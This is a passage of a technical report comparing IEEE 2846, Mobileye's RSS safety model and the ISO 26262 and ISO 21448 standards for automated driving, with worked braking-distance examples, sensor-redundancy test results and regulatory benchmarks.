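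Published measurements are another source, but they vary widely. The working group reviewed 30 technical documents for IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022). It found an average pedestrian speed of 1.5 m/s on a crossing without signals. The fastest jaywalker in one source reached 4.6 m/s, and another entry lists a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. In two seconds, these people would cover about 3, 9 and 25 metres. Assuming the average speed would underestimate many of the people who cross, but a car that assumed anyone at the kerb might run at the maximum would barely move in a town.

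In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried to derive the limits from traffic recordings. They used uniD, almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings include 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 vulnerable road users. A program treated one car after another as the automated vehicle and searched for four scenarios adapted from the standard. It then took the most extreme value that each type of road user reached in each scenario. The researchers left out response times, which the recordings do not contain.

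| Measured limit | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Motorcyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking, ahead of the car (m/s²) | 0.95 | 2.46 | 1.94 | 2.01 |
| Hardest acceleration, behind the car (m/s²) | 0.90 | 1.79 | 2.15 | 2.66 |
| Highest sideways speed, next to the car (m/s) | 0.22 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.31 |
| Highest forward speed, crossing the road (m/s) | 8.24 | 13.13 | – | – |

Some of these values would be dangerous as safety limits. In the 328 cases the program found of a car following another vehicle, the lead vehicle never braked harder than 2.01 m/s², a fifth of the German figure. With 2.01 m/s² as b₂, the RSS formula gives a safe gap of zero at 50 km/h. But the cars would collide if they started less than 2.2 metres apart, even if the lead vehicle never braked harder than the assumed limit, which is the flaw that Koopman and colleagues found.

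The sideways speed of zero for cyclists comes from only 73 cases and, taken literally, means cyclists never swerve. The gentlest braking by a vehicle behind was 0.0001 m/s², at which a car travelling at 50 km/h would need more than 900 kilometres to stop. Drivers often brake very gently in ordinary driving, which doesn't show how hard they would brake to avoid a crash.

Certad and colleagues caution that the pedestrian values for following rest on only three cases. A broader problem is that safety limits have to allow for emergencies, and three hours of data from a campus will contain few, if any. The values make more sense for setting up simulations of everyday traffic, which the researchers also propose.

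### The guide and the amendment

A limit that suits a campus may be wrong for a motorway. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, criticise IEEE 2846 for leaving open how the assumptions should depend on a car's operating conditions and intended behaviour. In their example of a German pedestrian crossing, it may be reasonable to assume that an adult who is not on the marked area will wait for the car to pass, but a child might walk out anyway, believing they have the right of way. A limit on walking speed does not distinguish these cases.

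IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice that IEEE (2025) approved in December 2024 and published in April 2025, addresses part of this problem. It helps developers identify which scenarios and road users matter under a car's operating conditions and update the assumptions as a scene unfolds. It also describes ways to find values and check them by analysing how the safety-related model behaves with them, but it leaves the choice of values to developers.

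The amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds scenarios such as lane changes and merging lanes, and more types of road user. It also explains how to build complicated scenarios from simple ones. Like the original, it does not prescribe how the automated car should behave.

IEEE has approved the amendment but has been late to publish it. The working group first planned to finish in early 2024, and IEEE (2024) then aimed to publish by the end of that year. In May 2026 the group's status report listed the amendment as a recent publication, although only the approved draft was on sale and the formal edition was due that summer. IEEE's catalogue page for the original standard lists the amendment as approved but gives no publication date.

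### Can two conforming cars still collide?

In October 2026, Li, Fiaschi and colleagues objected in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* that IEEE 2846 does not guarantee that conforming cars are safe with one another. They use a line of equally spaced cars travelling at the same speed to show how hard such a guarantee is. Each car passes a test if it is safe both ahead of and behind a reference car, but two cars that pass can still collide with each other.

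For example, suppose the cars travel at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart. The reference car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², so it stops in 50 metres. Car A brakes equally hard but takes 0.9 seconds to react, so it needs 58 metres. It can safely follow the reference car, which is 20 metres ahead and travels another 40 metres after it starts braking, giving A 60 metres to stop. Car B reacts as quickly as the reference car but brakes at 6.5 m/s². The reference car can barely stop in time behind B. But if A follows B, A has only about 51 metres to stop, so it hits B.

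Li and colleagues derive a stricter test. With one reference car, a new car must brake no harder than it and stop in no greater distance, unless the new car could safely follow even the hardest-braking car possible. Both A and B would fail. IEEE 2846 would not rule out this pair, because A's developer could assume gentler braking than B can manage. If both developers had to use the German figure of 10 m/s², their assumptions would agree, but the standard would still not require A to keep a longer gap.

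RSS does require the longer gap. Li and colleagues class it as a behavioural contract, a set of rules that keeps everyone safe as long as everyone follows them. They object that such contracts commit all developers in advance to one convention, which may not suit human drivers or the designs of future cars. Reference cars would let a regulator commit to a convention more gradually, by adding more cars to the test. Li and colleagues have not yet worked out how a regulator should choose the reference cars.

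## Do the behavioural rules complete the ISO standards or compete with them?

The behavioural rules mostly complete the ISO standards. RSS gives developers a following distance to implement and test, which neither ISO standard does, while ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 cover the sensors and electronics, which RSS assumes work correctly. The rules and the standards conflict on how much risk is acceptable and who decides.

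### One crash with four causes

In the earlier RSS example, one car follows another at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and needs a gap of 43 metres to be sure of stopping behind it. Suppose the lead car brakes to a standstill and the automated car behind runs into it. The table gives four possible causes. The impact speeds are calculated from the RSS formula and assume the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates for half a second before it brakes.

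| Cause | What happens | Impact speed | Documents that address the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed chip | The gap is 43 m, but the car brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 4 | 55 km/h | ISO 26262 |
| Camera misjudges distance | The gap is 35 m, but the camera measures 45 | 29 km/h | ISO 21448 |
| Driving policy follows too closely | The software keeps a gap of 30 m by design | 37 km/h | ISO 21448, RSS |
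| Lead car brakes harder than assumed | The gap is 43 m, but the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 23 km/h | ISO 21448, IEEE 2846 |

RSS can't detect the failed chip, but if the car's diagnostics do, the software can put the weaker braking into the formula. The safe gap then grows to 101 metres, so the car has to drop back or slow down.

RSS gives no protection against the camera error, because the software compares the measured 45 metres with the required 43 and detects no violation. If low sun caused a working camera to misjudge the distance, the cause falls under ISO 21448. If a memory fault corrupted the measurement, it falls under ISO 26262. IEEE 2846 excludes perception errors.

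The overlap is greatest for the driving policy. ISO 21448 treats an incomplete headway requirement as an insufficiency of specification, and the 30 metres specified here is 13 metres less than the RSS minimum of 43. If the developers had specified 43 metres and a programmer had typed 30, the same shortfall would be a software fault under ISO 26262.

If a developer assumes that the lead car will brake at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes harder, the developer's car can still crash into it, even if the developer followed both RSS and IEEE 2846. IEEE 2846 requires developers to consider a limit on the lead car's braking, and RSS uses that limit, but neither shows that 8 m/s² was too low. ISO 21448 gives the developer a reason to keep checking the figure, including after the cars are on sale.

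The ISO safety standards now cover bad driving decisions, because ISO 21448 includes the driving policy (ISO, 2022). When Mobileye published RSS in 2017, two years before the first SOTIF document, it could fairly say that they did not.

### Using them together

A developer can use all four documents in sequence. IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions to consider, the developer chooses values for them, and the RSS formula converts those values into a following distance for every pair of speeds. That distance can go into the vehicle-level SOTIF strategy that ISO 21448 calls for. Engineers then look for conditions that undermine it, such as spray that hides the lead car or a surface too slippery for the assumed braking.

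The check also depends on computer hardware. If a hardware fault disabled the path monitor in IEEE's example design, a bad plan could reach the brakes and steering unchecked, so developers need to apply ISO 26262 to the monitor itself.

Kim, Kim and Kim (2021), in *On the Integrated process of RSS model and ISO / DIS 21448*, try to join RSS to a draft of the SOTIF standard. They list conditions that cause trouble for sensors, including backlight, fog and mud, and combine them into unusual situations. In each situation, the car brakes if its lengthwise and sideways gaps to another vehicle are both shorter than RSS requires, and otherwise drives on. In their example, a car in the next lane swerves in front of the automated car to avoid an obstacle. With both cars at 100 km/h, the required gap is 39 metres.

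The process also has a gap, because its check uses the distance that the sensors report, and most of the listed conditions make sensors miss or misread objects. In fog thick enough to hide the other car, the sensors report no distance to compare. Kim and colleagues suggest slowing down under the RSS rule on limited visibility, which works only if the car detects the fog. They also took the car's braking value, 5.05 m/s², from the acceleration of a Genesis sport utility vehicle, and left simulation for later work.

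*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), whose authors include Mobileye researchers, starts from the point that a perception error causes a collision only in a critical driving situation, so the tolerable error rate depends on how often such situations arise. The paper uses recordings of ordinary driving on German motorways to calculate that a car needs a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ to average a million hours between collisions.

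The driving policy affects that result. A car that keeps longer gaps should meet fewer critical situations, so it could tolerate more perception errors. A developer who shortens the RSS gap to keep traffic moving may have to improve the cameras to compensate, which makes it hard to develop the driving policy and the perception system separately.

Any combination of the ISO standards and the behavioural rules is weak on how people interact with automation. Zhang, Lintern and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Study on Functional Safety, SOTIF and RSS* that ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and RSS all have gaps in this area, and they recommend adding methods from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines.

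### What happens when the sensors disagree

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of disengagements, the occasions when automated driving ended during supervised tests. Faults, which ISO 26262 covers, accounted for 14%, and functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 covers, accounted for 69%. ISO 21448 therefore seems to cover far more of the disengagements than ISO 26262, although the figures don't separate bad perception from bad decisions.

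Since development work never finds every insufficiency, Hanselaar and colleagues argue that a car also needs protection while it drives. An RSS monitor can provide some of that protection, but if it relies on the same perception as the planner, neither will detect a pedestrian that the perception system misses.

One remedy is to give the monitor extra perception systems. Hanselaar and colleagues simulated an RSS-based design with three separate perception systems and one planner. If a planned movement would break an RSS limit according to any of the three, the software replaces it with a prescribed response, usually braking.

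They compared this with their own design, the Safety Shell, which runs two or three complete driving systems in parallel. It checks each system's plan against what all of them detect, switches to another system if the current plan looks dangerous, and uses emergency braking as a last resort. The tests covered speeds from 29 to 90 km/h and introduced errors such as missed objects, wrong predictions and "ghosts" (objects that a sensor reports but that aren't there).

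| Test and result | One driving system, no check | RSS-based design | Safety Shell, two systems | Safety Shell, three systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system misses an object: collisions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One system misses an object: goal reached | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Two systems miss it: collisions | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two systems miss it: goal reached | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
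| Ghost pedestrian in the lane: goal reached | – | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ghost pedestrian in the lane: peak braking | – | 8 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |

The RSS-based design had no collisions in these tests, but it often got stuck. When a pedestrian was walking in the lane, it stopped behind them because it had no second planner to find a way around. It also stopped for a pedestrian who wasn't there, braking at 8 m/s², as hard as the lead car in the RSS example. On a real road, braking that hard could cause the rear-end crash that RSS is meant to prevent.

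This problem comes mostly from how the design combines its sensors, and much less from the RSS distances. The two-out-of-three vote that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017 would have ignored a ghost that only one system reported, but also a real pedestrian whom two systems missed. The RSS-based design avoided those collisions because one system was enough to trigger the brakes.

In this comparison, Hanselaar and colleagues tested their own invention with a rudimentary planner, and they warn against generalising from ten kinds of test. Still, when both designs had three perception systems, the three-system Safety Shell matched the RSS-based design on collisions and got the car to its destination far more often, though it needs two more complete driving systems.

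### Mobileye's own combination

Mobileye now treats RSS as one part of a larger method, which it set out in a 2024 paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Molnar, Granot, Shany and Shashua. AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises the paper. At the CES trade show in 2025, Shashua matched four types of error with remedies, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. RSS deals with planning errors, ISO 26262 with hardware failures and software bugs, ISO 21448 with errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track, and redundancy with rare errors that are hard to predict or reproduce.

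Mobileye doesn't offer RSS as a replacement for the ISO standards, but it divides the work more neatly than they do. ISO 21448 also covers planning errors, and its search for unknown hazardous scenarios targets the same kind of surprise that Mobileye relies on redundancy to handle.

That redundancy has to handle more than yes-or-no questions. Three sensing systems can vote on whether to brake, but they can't take a majority vote on a lane's position if they give three different answers. Mobileye's solution is "Primary-Guardian-Fallback" fusion, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz explain with this example in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. A primary system estimates where the lane is, and a guardian checks whether the estimate is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses a fallback system's estimate.

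The car uses a bad estimate only if at least two of the three are wrong. If each is wrong once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, this happens about three times in a million, the same as with a majority vote.

On 22 October 2026, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified that Mobileye's process for developing automatic emergency braking complies with ISO 21448, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026). TÜV SÜD audited how Mobileye identifies, assesses and reduces risks, including those from the limits of its sensors.

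The certificate is not evidence for or against RSS, which Gasgoo's report doesn't mention. Emergency braking is a driver-assistance function that acts when a frontal crash threatens, whereas RSS limits what a car may do as soon as its gap is too short. A sound process also doesn't prove that a formula's input values are right. TÜV SÜD had earlier recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 driving. Level 4 driving is closer to where RSS matters, but this recommendation also concerns how the company manages safety.

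### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

The IEEE overview of January 2022 makes the boldest claim against the ISO standards. It classes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as process standards and argues that a car built to them follows best practice but may not achieve acceptable risk. It concludes, "Only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk".

The acceptance criterion and validation target in ISO 21448 are a framework for acceptable risk by any ordinary meaning, so the claim that the standard lacks one is hard to defend. Neither ISO 21448 nor IEEE 2846 sets the numbers. In ISO 21448 they would measure how often people come to harm, while in IEEE 2846 they would define which behaviour by other road users a car must allow for.

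A car's following distance behind a lorry has to be calculated from a braking limit rather than an accident rate, but a regulator can't work out from that limit alone how many crashes to expect. Suppose a car meets a hard-braking vehicle once every 100 hours, and one such vehicle in 10,000 brakes harder than the developer assumed. The assumption then fails once in a million hours. The developer would use ISO's criterion to judge whether that rate is acceptable, and can do so only with data on how people brake.

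Mobileye's method uses both kinds of measure. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a self-driving system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and to eliminate unreasonable risk. The human benchmark is not very demanding. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* puts it at one injury accident per 50,000 hours of driving, and a system that only matched it would fall far short of the thousandfold improvement that Mobileye's researchers had in mind in 2017.

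The second requirement exists because an average can hide unacceptable behaviour. Human statistics include drunk and texting drivers, so a car could do better than the average and still do something no careful person would. In two Mobileye examples reported by Driving Vision News, failing to respond to a baby lying on the road is an unreasonable risk, however rarely it happens, while two tyres going flat at once is a reasonable one.

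Most cases are harder to place. Mobileye describes a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on an electric bike might shoot out at any moment. A car that could always stop in time would have to crawl, which no human driver does. Mobileye wants regulators to settle such trade-offs, but the 2024 method only requires the system's supplier to be open about the trade-off it has chosen.

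Where the line falls also changes what counts as a failure. Mobileye's goal for the driving policy is zero failures, meaning that the car never causes an accident. In the fourth crash in the table, the automated car kept the required gap and responded properly, so it would not be responsible under RSS. The crash would still count towards an accident rate under ISO 21448. A company could therefore truthfully report both a driving policy with no failures and a disappointing crash record.

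### The human driver as a benchmark

Regulators have tended to compare automated cars with a good human driver. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, uses the standard of a "competent and careful" driver. Its guidance models a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g.

The regulation also contains a formula for vehicles that cut in. If the other vehicle holds a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

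time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another moves in front of it at 30 km/h. The limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. With the values from the earlier example, RSS asks the driver who cuts in to leave 46 metres.

Under RSS, the other driver would therefore be at fault for cutting in at a gap of 20 metres, but the UN rule would still require the automated car to avoid the crash. The two are compatible because RSS also requires a car to compensate for other people's mistakes where it can. The UN formula quantifies how much a car must be able to compensate for. A company that used RSS only to assign blame would not meet the UN requirement.

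Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also refers to "careful and competent human drivers" in setting the level of safety its principles should achieve. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles are closer to ISO 21448, in that manufacturers define the acceptance criteria. The rules give an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, about a tenth of the fatal accident rate that Mobileye's researchers gave for American drivers. None of these rules requires a developer to use RSS. A developer who uses it still has to show that the car avoids the crashes a good driver would avoid, or that it causes few enough deaths per hour of operation.
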